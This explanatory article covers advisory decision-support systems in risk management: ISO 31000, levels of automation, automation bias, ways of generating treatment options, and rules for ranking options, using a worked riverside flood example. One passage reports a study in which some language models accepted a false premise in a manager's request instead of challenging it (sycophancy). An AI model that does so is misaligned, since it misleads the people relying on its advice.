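# Advisory decision-support systems in risk management

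## What an advisory system does in a risk decision

An advisory decision-support system is software that assesses a risk, or proposes ways of dealing with it, and leaves the choice to a person. For example, a loan officer may see a credit score beside an application, or a physician may read a computer's list of possible diagnoses before ordering a test. The decision-maker is the person who has the authority to choose and is accountable for the choice. An option is any course of action open to the decision-maker, including doing nothing.

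Managers have had decision support systems (DSS) since the 1970s. In *A Review and Critique of DSS*, Konsynski, Stohr and McGee (1992) trace the idea to a growing belief that the computers of the day handled routine work well but helped managers little with anything harder. They note that better hardware was also putting computing power in managers' hands at the time. They list ten attributes that various writers have demanded of a DSS, but keep only two as necessary. The system must support decision-makers rather than replace them, and people must use it for decisions that no fixed procedure settles completely. Decisions about risk often meet the second condition.

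### Risk and the cycle of managing it

Many organisations use ISO 31000, the guidelines published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), as their reference. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and this effect can be good or bad. *The role of decision-making support systems in risk management*, by Mora, Phillips-Wren and Wang, is closer to everyday speech and defines risk management as anticipating possible negative events, estimating their effects and acting against them.

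On either definition, people usually describe a risk by its likelihood (the chance that something happens) and its consequence (what the event does to the objectives). Suppose a firm keeps its stock in a warehouse beside a river. Each year there is a 2% chance of a flood that would destroy goods worth $3 million. Multiplying the two figures gives an expected loss of $60,000 a year. Petty theft with a 60% chance of costing $100,000 each year has the same expected loss, but the firm could absorb the theft and might not survive the flood. Combining likelihood and consequence into a single number can hide that difference, which is a good reason to keep them separate for as long as possible.

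Before assessing any risks, an organisation following the ISO guidelines sets its risk criteria: how much and what type of risk it may take, and how it will measure likelihood and consequence. It then follows five steps.

Identification means finding and describing the risks, including those whose sources the firm does not control. Analysis means working out how likely each event is, how bad it would be, and how well the existing controls work. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a flood wall or a rule about where to store goods. Evaluation compares the result with the criteria. The firm may then consider treatment, do nothing further, keep its present controls, study the risk more closely or rethink its objectives. Treatment means choosing a response, carrying it out and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Monitoring and review accompany every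 stage because rivers and warehouses change.

ISO notes that this process is iterative in practice, although people often present it as a sequence. A treatment may fail or introduce a new risk that needs managing. ISO also advises analysts to tell decision-makers about the assumptions, exclusions and limits of technique behind an analysis, and acknowledges that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify. An advisory system that prints only "2%" does not follow that advice. ISO offers ISO 31000 as guidance, not for certification. It confirmed the text in 2023 and now lists it for revision.

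The guidelines name seven options for the treatment step, six of which fit under four headings. The firm can *avoid* the risk by giving up the riverside site. It can *reduce* the risk, which covers three of ISO's options: removing the source, changing the likelihood (a barrier) and changing the consequence (higher shelving). It can *share* the risk through insurance or a contract. Or it can *accept* the risk, provided the decision is informed. ISO's remaining option, taking or increasing a risk to pursue an opportunity, follows from its definition of risk, which includes uncertainty that can bring gains. A firm can combine treatments, for example by building the barrier and insuring against the remaining risk.

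### Where the software comes in

The ISO cycle describes what an organisation does about a risk. A description of decision-making itself helps to show which parts of that work a computer can take over. The standard one, from Herbert Simon's *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), divides a decision into three phases. *Intelligence*, in the military sense, is the search for conditions that call for a decision. *Design* is inventing, developing and analysing possible courses of action. *Choice* is selecting one of them.

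In the risk management cycle, Simon's intelligence phase covers identifying a risk and finding out whether it needs attention, so it includes most of analysis and evaluation. Design and choice both fall within treatment, where the firm draws up its options and then picks among them. Monitoring starts a new round of intelligence. The phases match the cycle only loosely, as Simon would have expected. He described them as "wheels within wheels". For example, designing a flood barrier raises questions about soil and cost, and each of these needs its own small round of intelligence, design and choice.

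*A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Scott Morton, 1971) uses these phases to sort decisions by how far a computer could handle them. A decision is fully *structured* when someone can write down rules for all three phases. The paper's example is reordering stock where demand, delivery times and costs are well known. A reorder is needed when stock falls below a set level, and a formula then gives the quantity, which leaves no choice to make. The textbook form of the formula is Q = √(2DS/H), where Q is the quantity to order, D is yearly demand, S is the cost of placing an order and H is the cost of holding one unit for a year.

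An *unstructured* decision has no such rules in any phase, so the person must supply judgement, evaluation and even the definition of the problem. Gorry and Scott Morton placed company acquisitions and new products towards the unstructured end of the range. In a *semi-structured* decision, one or two of the phases follow rules and the rest do not. They saw the greatest potential for interactive systems in these decisions, with the computer working through the parts that people understand and the manager handling the rest.

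The flood decision is of this middle kind. Estimating the chance of a flood is fairly structured if there is a long record of river levels. Listing the possible treatments is less structured, and deciding how much the firm should spend each year to avoid a rare but ruinous loss is hardly structured at all. Konsynski and colleagues report another way of drawing the distinction, in which a decision is unstructured to the extent that its objectives are unclear or in conflict, its alternatives are hard to determine, and the effects of those alternatives are uncertain. Many decisions about risk treatment have all three problems.

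Gorry and Scott Morton insisted that the boundary between structured and unstructured decisions moves. Well-paid middle managers once used their skill and experience to decide when to reorder stock, but by 1971 a formula did it better, on average, for standard items. So "unstructured" describes what people currently understand about a decision, not a permanent limit on machines. They expected managers to still have plenty of work, because they saw ten more problems waiting for every one solved.

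### Expert systems and advisory systems

The same distinction separates expert systems from advisory systems, two kinds of software meant to provide expertise. An *expert system* holds a specialist's knowledge in a form that a computer can apply. *Advisory Systems to Support Decision Making* (Beemer and Gregg, 2008) assigns expert systems to narrow, well-defined problems, and advisory systems to less structured situations that have no single correct answer. For example, an engineer can diagnose a pump fault from a pattern of readings and open the pump to check the answer. Whether to replace the pump this year, insure against its failure or live with the risk depends on budgets, other plans and how much disruption the owner will tolerate.

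The two families also have different goals. According to Konsynski and colleagues, an expert system succeeds most completely when it replaces the human expert, and its builders regard any remaining need for a person as a shortcoming. Builders of decision support systems aim from the start to help people explore a problem and draw their own conclusions. In practice, the categories overlap. An advisory system may contain an expert system that diagnoses the pump, and many systems intended as expert systems end up advising people because the problem proved too hard to automate.

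Decision automation is a related but separate category. *Decision Systems Redux* (Power, Heavin and Keenan, 2019) uses this term for software that itself chooses among predefined solutions in a specific, repetitive task, such as approving loans, setting prices or trading shares. The same credit model can therefore be part of an advisory system at one bank, where a person makes the lending decision, and part of an automated system at another.

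### Four kinds of output

What the decision-maker receives from an advisory system takes one of four forms, and each leaves a different amount of work undone.

A *risk score* gives the size or likelihood of a risk without recommending what to do about it. Power and colleagues describe an early design of this kind, the Probabilistic Information Processing system, which Ward Edwards and others proposed in 1968. People judged how strongly each piece of evidence favoured one hypothesis over another, and a computer combined their judgements using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose that one pump in ten is faulty, so the odds of a fault are 1 to 9. An engineer judges a first reading to be three times as likely from a faulty pump as from a sound one, and a second reading four times as likely. If the readings are independent given the pump's condition,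 the computer multiplies the odds by both numbers to get 1/9 × 3 × 4 = 12/9, which is a probability of about 57%.

A *single recommendation* presents one option, or one risk level, as best or correct. JUDGE, another 1960s system in the survey by Power and colleagues, used experts' judgements of each target's value to calculate how many aircraft to send on a close air support mission. The officer in charge of such a system decides whether to accept that figure.

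A *ranked list* shows several options in order of merit. For the warehouse, a program might add each option's yearly cost to the expected flood loss that remains. If a barrier costs $15,000 a year and cuts the chance of a flood reaching the stock to 0.5%, its total is $30,000. Higher shelving, which costs $5,000 a year and limits the damage to $2 million, totals $45,000. Doing nothing totals $60,000, and full insurance comes last with a premium of $75,000. If the program instead ranks the options by the largest loss the firm could suffer in one year, insurance moves from last place to first. The order depends on the criterion someone chose, and a decision-maker who sees only the list may never learn what it was.

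An *unranked set* leaves the person to rank the options. In 1963 Andrew Vazsonyi combined a method for scheduling large projects with an interactive computer, so that a manager could look over what he called "a wide panorama of suboptimum alternatives" before choosing one. An unranked set is still a selection, because the decision-maker sees only the options that the system's designers, data or search procedure produced.

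### Who does how much

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank arrived at the best-known scale for dividing work between person and machine while studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, distinguished ten levels, which later writers usually give in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
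| 1 | Offers no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines |
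| 10 | Acts without regard to the person |

Advisory systems occupy levels 2 to 4. Level 5 is also advisory, since nothing happens until someone agrees. At level 6 the system acts unless someone objects, so a decision-maker who is busy or away from the desk has in effect approved the action. The boundary also matters legally because some laws require human oversight of high-stakes systems.

A single ladder, however, has no obvious rung for a risk score, which proposes no action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, addressed this by separating four functions that a machine can take over, namely acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. Designers can set the level of automation for each function separately. At the warehouse, gauges may record the river level and software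 may compute the chance of a flood with no human help, while the manager alone decides whether to move the stock and the staff move it by hand. A risk score automates analysis, while a single recommendation also automates part of selecting the decision. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes the work people do as well as removing tasks from it. A manager who used to read the gauges and now reads a percentage is doing a different job, and may become less aware of how the river is behaving.

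### Following advice and departing from it

Any of these outputs can be wrong, and people sometimes follow a wrong one. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary information that is available and correct. It leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when the system advises against a barrier and the manager agrees despite having a surveyor's accurate report that the river has changed course. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when no alarm sounds and nobody checks a nearby gauge.

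An *override* is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. The term is neutral, because an override may correct a bad recommendation or reject a good one. *Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A person who always agrees with the system fails this standard whenever the system is wrong, but a person who agrees half the time may fail it more often by accepting bad recommendations and overriding good ones.

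These definitions apply only if someone can tell what was right, and judging that in a risk decision takes care. One flood does not refute an estimate of 2%, but a long run of such estimates can be checked, because events given a 2% chance should happen about twice in a hundred cases. The choice of treatment is harder to judge, because it also depends on what the firm values. Fischhoff, in *Human Decision Making*, writes that the hallmark of a good decision is that it makes the best of what people knew, or could have known, at the time. By that test, ignoring the surveyor is a bad decision whether or not the river floods, and a manager who declines the barrier for sound reasons has decided well even if it floods the following spring.

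## Finding more options for treating a risk

A decision-maker can choose only among options that somebody has put forward. If nobody at the riverside warehouse thinks of storing the goods upstairs during the wet months, the firm may carefully compare its barrier and its insurance policy and still miss the cheapest treatment. Fischhoff's test of a good decision considers what people could have known at the time, and it seems fair to include the options they could have thought of.

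Most research on decisions starts with a set of options already given. The psychologist Charles Gettys suspected that the field should first have studied how people come up with options, since choosing well from a poor list gains little. He spent six years at the University of Oklahoma studying this.

### What people leave off their lists

*Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) reports the results of this programme. The work on generating actions was later published in a journal as *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987). In the first experiment, students played representatives on a committee dealing with the university's shortage of parking. They wrote down every action they could think of, with no time limit. The researchers pooled the answers, sorted them into broad strategies and variations on each, and collected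 ratings of how much good each action would do. The pooled list gives only a minimum for the number of possible actions, because more students would have added more ideas.

The typical student wrote down 11 actions, of which two or three were good enough to be serious candidates. The students' pooled list contained 25 such candidates. Nearly two-thirds of the students proposed a multi-storey car park, an idea the student newspaper had covered heavily at the time. Only 7% proposed the highest-rated action, improving the local trolley and transit services.

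Paying people made little difference in a follow-up experiment. One group could earn up to $1 for each action, depending on its quality, and another earned 50 cents for each action regardless of quality. The group paid for quality did about as well as an unpaid group. The group paid for quantity did somewhat better, but people in all three groups came up with only two or three good actions each.

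The researchers also asked the students how many good actions they had missed. The students typically said about three, but they had missed over 20. Gettys argues that people judge what is missing by searching the same memory that failed to supply it, so a poor search also makes the list look complete. He compares this to high blood pressure, which the patient does not notice. This matters for the design of advisory systems because a decision-maker who believes the list is complete has no reason to press a button marked "more options".

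People have similar trouble listing explanations, which is relevant to identifying risks. When Gettys's subjects listed explanations for a set of facts, their lists included the correct one only about half the time. Car mechanics did little better at explaining a fault than people with no training.

Expertise may help more with actions, though the evidence is thin. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) asked 12 graduate students in psychology how their own department could keep attracting good students. The students averaged 26 distinct actions each, against 12 in the earlier parking experiment, but the comparison is loose because the problems were different. The same graduate students also beat undergraduates on a problem outside their field, and they scored about twice as high on a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. A talent for producing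 varied ideas may explain their success better than knowledge of the subject does. For the warehouse, this means that having the best flood engineer write the list of options does not guarantee that it will be complete.

All of this work on actions came from one laboratory, mostly with students and mostly on the parking problem, and Gettys invited sceptics to repeat it. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) later studied important decisions in people's own lives and found similar results. When the full set of good options was not obvious, people identified less than half of it.

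Students who returned to the problem after a week mostly added minor variations on their earlier ideas. Discussion in small groups added about 7%, and most of the gain was variations on someone else's idea. Having people work alone and then pool their lists worked better. Training people to analyse and define the problem also broadened the range of options they proposed.

### Starting from objectives

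The decision analyst Ralph Keeney developed value-focused thinking, a method that starts with what the decision-maker wants to achieve. He has long argued that people make the mistake of starting with the most obvious options and asking which is best. In Keeney (2021), the steps are to define the decision, identify the complete set of objectives, and then create a range of good alternatives.

The method depends on distinguishing two kinds of objective. A *fundamental objective* is something the decision-maker cares about for its own sake, such as keeping staff safe. A *means objective* matters only because it serves a fundamental one. "Keep the water out of the building" is a means objective, because an owner would not mind water that caused no injury, damage or interruption to work. Stating the objective this way also steers people towards walls and pumps before they have started looking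 for options.

A program can lead someone through the method without any artificial intelligence. It first prompts the user for the objectives, each written as a verb, a thing and a direction, such as "minimise injuries", "minimise days of lost production", "minimise pollution of the river" and "minimise yearly cost". It then shows each objective in turn and prompts the user for options that would serve it if no other objective mattered. For injuries, the user might think of a river alarm and a rule for closing the site. For lost production, the options might include raising the electrical equipment, holding finished goods elsewhere or agreeing with another manufacturer to take over urgent orders. For pollution, the user might think of moving the chemical tanks uphill. A manager who had asked only how to keep the water out would probably have thought of few of these options.

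When Gettys's group gave people the core of a general strategy, they could usually work out specific actions from it, but when given a specific action, they rarely saw the general strategy behind it or found its other uses. Prompting people with a blank heading such as "share the risk" should therefore help them find more options than a worked example such as "buy flood insurance" would.

Experiments on objectives support this. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found that people's lists were incomplete because they considered too narrow a range of objectives and did not think deeply enough within it. They tried several remedies, including sample objectives, categories and a plain challenge to do better. Category names helped, and so did the challenge when it came with a warning that important objectives were missing. This fits the parking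 studies, since people who think they have finished need a reason to continue.

Completeness at this stage also affects the later choice. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cites research by Paul Nutt in which organisations that used a wider set of criteria made better decisions, but firms often judged their strategic alternatives on too few criteria.

### Searching for plans that differ

Prompts help people think of options, and a computer can also search for them if an analyst already has a mathematical model of the problem. Analysts usually ask it for only the optimal plan. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, objected that no model of a public planning problem contains everything that matters, because some objectives are hard to measure and others come to light only when people see a plan and dislike it. A plan that scores slightly below the optimum in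 the model may therefore be the best one in practice. They used the optimum as a starting point for finding very different plans that perform nearly as well in the model.

Their procedure, Hop, Skip and Jump, works as follows for a problem in which the aim is to keep cost down:

1. Find the plan x* with the lowest cost, and call that cost f*.
2. Set a slack s, the extra cost that the decision-maker will tolerate for the sake of variety. Every plan x with a cost f(x) ≤ (1 + s)f* now qualifies.
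3. Among the qualifying plans, find the one that makes least use of whatever the first plan used. In symbols, minimise Σxₖ over every activity k that was above zero in x*.
4. Add the new plan's activities to the sum and repeat, until the search brings in no new activity.

An invented example shows the steps. A riverside plant faces a 2% chance each year of a flood that would cost it $50 million, so doing nothing costs an expected $1.0 million a year. A wall costs $0.6 million a year and prevents 80% of floods. Raising the electrical equipment costs $0.25 million a year and halves the loss when a flood comes. If the two measures work independently, the plant has four possible plans:

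| Plan | Yearly cost of the measures | Expected yearly flood loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Build the wall | $0.6m | $0.2m | $0.8m |
| Raise the electrics | $0.25m | $0.5m | $0.75m |
| Do both | $0.85m | $0.1m | $0.95m |

The optimal plan is to raise the electrics, at $0.75 million. With a slack of 10%, the cut-off is $0.825 million. The computer then searches for a plan under the cut-off that leaves the electrics alone, and finds the wall, at $0.8 million. The next pass excludes both measures, which leaves only doing nothing. That is over the cut-off, so the search ends with two plans.

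An ordinary optimiser would have shown the manager only one of these options, yet they leave the plant with very different risks. The wall leaves a 0.4% yearly chance of losing the full $50 million, while raising the electrics leaves a 2% chance of losing $25 million. The difference in total cost is also too small to trust. The wall would be slightly cheaper if the true chance of a flood were 2.4%, and river-level records are rarely good enough to distinguish that from 2%.

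The slack is a matter of judgement, and the list depends on it. At 5%, the cut-off falls to about $0.79 million and the wall drops off the list. Doing both leaves the smallest flood loss of the four options, so an owner who fears ruin more than a steady expense would want to see it, but it would need a slack of about 27% to qualify. An analyst should try several values before treating a list as complete.

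A deeper limit is that the computer can combine only the activities that somebody has entered. If the model has no variable for moving the plant, the method cannot produce that option, however much slack is allowed. Hop, Skip and Jump works well against settling on one plan too early, but it cannot supply ideas that people left out at the start, so the search through objectives has to come first.

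### A working system: RODOS

The European nuclear-emergency system RODOS (Real-time On-line Decision Support) is a full-scale example of this kind of search. European research institutes developed it with support from the European Commission in the years after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, when neighbouring countries had responded to the same fallout in conflicting ways. Teams that advise on protecting the public after a release of radioactive material use it.

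The system first combines weather data, radiation measurements and an estimate of the release to predict where the material will travel and what doses people will receive. It then simulates protective actions, such as sheltering indoors, taking iodine tablets, evacuating and restricting food, and estimates the dose each would avert and the resources it would need. A final module evaluates strategies, which combine actions in different places.

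A computer is useful here because there can be far more combinations of actions than people could write down while a plume is moving. If an emergency team divides the surroundings into six districts and can choose nothing, sheltering, sheltering with iodine, or evacuation for each, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible strategies. RODOS uses rules to discard impractical strategies and ranks the rest with weights that reflect how much the users care about health, cost and other criteria. The team then decides, and may choose a strategy that is lower on the list or not on it at all.

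RODOS simulates the consequences of each strategy, whereas the flood model takes them as given. But RODOS also works from a fixed catalogue of actions, and its predictions can be no more accurate than the estimate of the release, which is often poor in the first hours. The ten highest-ranked of 4,096 strategies may also be nearly the same, differing only in a few districts. A team that wants distinct alternatives needs a test of difference as well as a score, and Hop, Skip and Jump provides that test.

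### Asking a language model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, answers written requests by drawing on patterns in an enormous body of writing. It can propose treatment options that nobody entered into a program, which makes it attractive when a list of options is incomplete.

*Automating Alternative Generation in Decision-Making* (Kostiuk, Seyfried and Reed, 2025) compared the options that Reddit users suggested in response to 106 requests for advice with those from three small models from 2024. The models produced distinct options that no user had raised, and a manual check of a sample found these useful overall. The models also missed important options that users had raised. Models of that size are now outdated, so the result is weak evidence of how much a current model would miss.

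*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes the most relevant trial, which randomised 305 MBA students to test when to start using a language model. The design comes from *LLMs in Strategic Decision Making* (Kim, Lin and Wu, 2024), the registration of what appears to be the same trial. Students read a short case about a firm with falling profits, worked out the possible causes and listed the firm's strategic options. One group worked unaided, a second used a language model for both tasks, and a third used it only to list the options.

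Students produced more options with the model's help, but their options became less strategic when they also used it to formulate the problem. This did not happen in the group that formulated the problem alone and then used the model. The registered plan was to sort options into strategic and operational ones, so "less strategic" probably means more proposals for running the existing business better and fewer about what business to be in. For the riverside plant, the equivalent would be a long list of pumps, drains and seals with no mention of moving.

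The working paper proposes *anchoring* as the reason, meaning that the first figure or proposal a person sees pulls every later judgement towards it. On this account, the students accepted the model's description of the problem and then searched only within it. The researchers inferred this explanation from the results and did not test it separately. According to its registration, the trial dates from February 2024, and a current model might formulate the problem better. But a better formulation could still anchor people, and a persuasive one might do so more strongly. The finding about timing is therefore more likely to last than any finding about the quality of the model's ideas.

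There is also a case for using the model in the first stage. *When humans and large language models collaborate* argues that models can help people find problems by offering alternative framings, because people tend to settle for the first adequate one. It also argues that this collaboration needs structure because models have biases and make errors. The two positions are compatible if people write down their own statement of the problem before asking the model for alternatives. The MBA trial did not test this approach, so it is unknown whether it would avoid the loss of focus.

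Having more ideas does not necessarily improve judgement. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* reports an experiment in which 348 people judged which of two start-ups would do better. Using a language model changed how they pictured the problem but did not significantly change how well they predicted the outcome. They also reported more information overload and felt less ownership of their reasoning. Because they were predicting an outcome rather than drawing up options, the result is only a warning, but it suggests that someone should trim a long machine-made list before a busy manager reads it.

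### Objectives from a machine

If options should come from objectives, a decision-maker might also ask the model for the objectives. *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (Simon and Siebert, 2025) tested this against six published studies in which decision analysts had worked out objectives for an organisation or a policy. Several concerned risk, including studies on evacuating large buildings and planning cybersecurity. For each study, GPT-4o Mini produced one list of objectives from a simple request and another from detailed instructions. The researchers scored all 12 lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and authors from the original studies reviewed the scores.

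The individual objectives were mostly sound, with median scores of 5 or more for being measurable, clear and something the decision could affect. However, the lists as a whole were poor, with medians of 3 or below for completeness, conciseness and freedom from overlap. Most contained 20 objectives, many of them means objectives, and the detailed instructions that explicitly ruled out means objectives barely helped.

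The gaps could be serious. For building evacuations, both lists left out the risk to rescuers and the effect on friends and relatives, so a planner using either list would have had no prompt to look for options that protect rescuers. The lists were nearly complete for energy decisions in a defence department. Simon and Siebert suggest this is because the published objectives came from public documents that the model had probably been trained on. If so, a model's list may be least complete for an unusual local risk, where the decision-maker needs the most help.

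The model produced better lists of objectives when the researchers combined two prompting techniques. They gave it several ways to think of objectives, such as imagining an ideal alternative, and they criticised its first list and asked for another. In the cybersecurity case, the score for avoiding overlap rose from 2 to 5. Completeness rose only from 3 to 4, and in a second case, on drug development, it fell slightly. The criticism also had to come from someone who knew value-focused thinking, and most managers don't know it.

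The title can mislead, because the standard was a set of objectives that specialists had built and defended in a journal article, and an ordinary manager would probably fall well short of it too. Keeney reviewed the two lists on evacuation and thought them "better than most individuals could create" but still unfit for a serious analysis. The model is also old. Simon and Siebert found broadly similar results with larger models from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but current models may well follow the instruction about means objectives. Treating a machine's list as raw material is likely to remain good practice even as models change.

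That study's journal, *Decision Analysis*, has since published more work of this kind. In *Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models and Human Inputs to a Decision*, Abbas, Hupman and Monger (2026) propose a common framework for judging what models and people each contribute, with two benchmark cases. *LAMDA* gives a language model the role of decision analyst, which Simon and Siebert reserve for a person.

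### How the question changes the answer

A language model's suggestions also depend on how someone describes the problem. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 30 management scenarios with ambiguities such as a vague goal or a missing time limit. After the models looked for the ambiguities and people resolved them, the models' advice was better at every level of management, most of all in keeping within the stated constraints. "Protect the plant from flooding" is similarly ambiguous because it omits the budget, the deadline and whether the plant may be moved.

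The researchers also gave the models instructions that rested on a false assumption. Some models challenged it, while others went along with it, a failing known as *sycophancy*. A manager who wrongly writes "since the river cannot rise above the old bank, suggest cheaper protection" may therefore get a list of options that rely on that mistake. Asking the model to criticise the premise first is easy, but it does not reliably prevent this.

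The wording of a risk description can change the advice even when the description is correct and complete. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models with pairs of questions that gave the same probability as a gain or as a loss, such as a 98% chance of a dry year or a 2% chance of a flood. The change of wording altered the category of the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. Reversals from yes to no were rare, so most of the changes were between neighbouring kinds of advice. In a matched comparison, first converting the probability to one standard form reduced the rate of changes to 6.7%. An organisation can build that conversion into its template so that managers don't have to remember it.

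### When everyone gets the same ideas

Pooling lists of options works because people overlook different things. If ten managers consult the same language model and get the same suggestions, pooling their lists may add few options to any one list.

*Mean Articulation Machines* gives some reason to expect this. It argues that language models recombine patterns from their training text and favour those that occur often. If so, a model should produce a treatment that thousands of documents mention, such as a flood wall, more readily than one suited to a particular bend in a river.

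The direct evidence comes mainly from studies of writing. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* reviews several of them. In one, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that help from a language model made individual stories more creative and enjoyable, but also more like one another. Padmakumar and He (2023) found that how similar people's texts were depended on how similar the model's suggestions had been, so the effect is not inevitable. Boussioux and colleagues (2024) studied a crowdsourcing contest for business ideas and likewise argue that suitable prompts can make a model's output more varied.

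Findings about stories may not apply to risk treatments, and similarity is sometimes harmless. If a wall is the best option for every plant on the river, every plant should hear about it. The danger is that all the lists may omit the same problem. For example, the plants may all rely on the same contractor for emergency pumps and discover during the flood that he can serve only one of them. A manager who sees only one list can't detect this, but someone who oversees several sites could compare the lists and check whether the same option or omission recurs.

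### An order of work

Together, the studies favour having people work first and then bringing in the machine in stages. None of them tests the whole sequence. Simon and Siebert come closest with a four-step procedure for objectives, but they only illustrate it with an example that starts from a made-up human list and do not test it.

At the riverside plant, the work would begin with several people who know different parts of the site. Before opening any software, each would write down alone what the decision is about, what the plant must protect and what it could do. This preserves the differences between their lists and keeps them from anchoring on the software's output. Writing down their own views first would also help guard against automation bias later. Someone would then merge the lists, show the group the objectives and the four headings (avoid, reduce, share, accept), and warn them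 that good options are almost certainly missing.

The group then gives a language model its own statement of the problem, the constraints and the flood probability in a standard form. It asks the model what is wrong with the statement, then which objectives are missing, and then for options under one objective at a time. Separate conversations or different models are more likely to produce variety than one long exchange. In Simon and Siebert's demonstration, people started with nine objectives and the machine with 12. Six matched, and the merged list kept those and three others. A person then edited the nine down to six. Options also need merging and editing, because a model can as easily offer 20 versions of a pump as 20 different ideas.

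Calculation is worthwhile only after this. The analyst estimates the cost and effect of each surviving option, enters them all in the model and runs the search with more than one slack. For the plant, the options might then include stock held at another site, a standby manufacturer and relocation, as well as the wall and the raised electrics. Doing nothing stays on the list for comparison, even at $1.0 million a year.

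## Comparing the options and showing them to the decision-maker

The riverside plant now has a list of options and an estimate of what each would cost and prevent. A person or program must now rank them. The four plans from the flood model illustrate this: do nothing, build a wall that stops four floods in five, raise the electrical equipment to halve the $50 million damage, or do both.

### The rule behind a ranking

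A program needs a rule to rank options, and the usual one is to put the option with the lowest *expected loss* first. This is the option a that minimises Σ p(s)L(a, s), where s runs over everything that might happen, p(s) is its probability and L(a, s) is the loss from having chosen a when s happens. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule as the benchmark for an ideal decision-maker, who knows the true probabilities, whereas a plant manager has only estimates of them.

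Two other rules do without probabilities. The *worst-case* rule ranks options by the largest loss each could bring. The *regret* rule asks how much more an option cost than the option that would have been best in hindsight, and ranks options by the largest such gap. Both start from what each option would cost in each kind of year, here in millions of dollars:

| Option | No flood | Flood that the wall can hold | Flood that overtops the wall |
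|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Build the wall | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50.6 |
| Raise the electrics | 0.25 | 25.25 | 25.25 |
| Do both | 0.85 | 0.85 | 25.85 |

To find the wall's regret, go down each column. In a dry year the best choice was to do nothing, so the wall's regret is 0.6. In a flood that the wall holds, nothing beats the wall and its regret is zero. In a flood that overtops it, raising the electrics alone would have cost 25.25, so the regret is 25.35, and that is the figure that counts. With a 2% yearly chance of a flood, the rules give these orders:

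| Rule | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Electrics (0.75) | Wall (0.8) | Both (0.95) | Nothing (1.0) |
| Worst case | Electrics (25.25) | Both (25.85) | Nothing (50) | Wall (50.6) |
| Regret | Both (0.85) | Electrics (24.65) | Wall (25.35) | Nothing (49.4) |

The wall is a close second on expected loss but last on worst-case loss, behind doing nothing, because an owner whose wall fails has paid for the wall as well as the damage. The worst-case comparison ignores probability, so it is a poor reason to reject a wall that makes the disaster five times less likely. Expected loss gives too little weight to the worst case for the owner of a single plant. It better suits a company with a hundred sites, where good years at some sites offset bad years at others. Doing both comes third on expected loss but first on regret, because it never costs over $0.85 million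 more than the option that turns out to be best.

*Weighted criteria*, which RODOS also uses, accommodate objectives that are hard to convert into money. The program scores each option on each criterion, often from 0 for the worst option on the list to 100 for the best. It then multiplies each score by the weight users gave that criterion and adds up the results for each option.

Suppose the plant adds a second criterion, the yearly chance that water enters the site, as a proxy for injuries and pollution. This chance is 0.4% with the wall and 2% without. On total cost, the electrics score 100, the wall 80, both measures 20 and doing nothing 0. On water entering the site, the two plans with a wall score 100 and the others 0. If cost has 90% of the weight, the electrics score highest overall, with 90 points to the wall's 82.

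If someone adds full insurance to the list, at $1.25 million a year, it scores 0 on both criteria because it is the most expensive option and keeps no water out. It also sets a new bottom for the cost scale, which raises the wall's cost score from 80 to 90 and its total to 91. The wall now beats the electrics because of an option that nobody would choose. An analyst can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale before scoring and asking for the weights in terms of those ends. For example, the analyst can ask how much it matters to cut the chance of water on the site from 2% to 0.4%, compared with saving half a million dollars a year.

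### Where the order reverses

Even when everyone agrees on the rule, a ranking conceals how much it depends on the estimates. For the expected-loss ranking, it takes only a little algebra to find out. Let p be the yearly probability of a flood. One flood in five gets past the wall and does $50 million of damage, so the wall costs 0.6 + 10p in millions of dollars a year. Raising the electrics costs 0.25 + 25p. The two are equal when 0.35 = 15p, which gives p = 2.33%. Doing the same for the other pairs produces a complete map:

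| Yearly chance of a flood | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | Do nothing |
| 1% to 2.33% | Raise the electrics |
| 2.33% to 5% | Build the wall |
| Above 5% | Do both |

The 2% estimate is a third of a percentage point from the boundary. If it comes from two floods in a hundred years of records, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%, and every option in the table is cheapest somewhere in that range. The ranking is also sensitive to other estimates. With p held at 2%, the wall ties for cheapest if it stops 85% of floods instead of 80%, or if a flood costs $58 million instead of $50 million.

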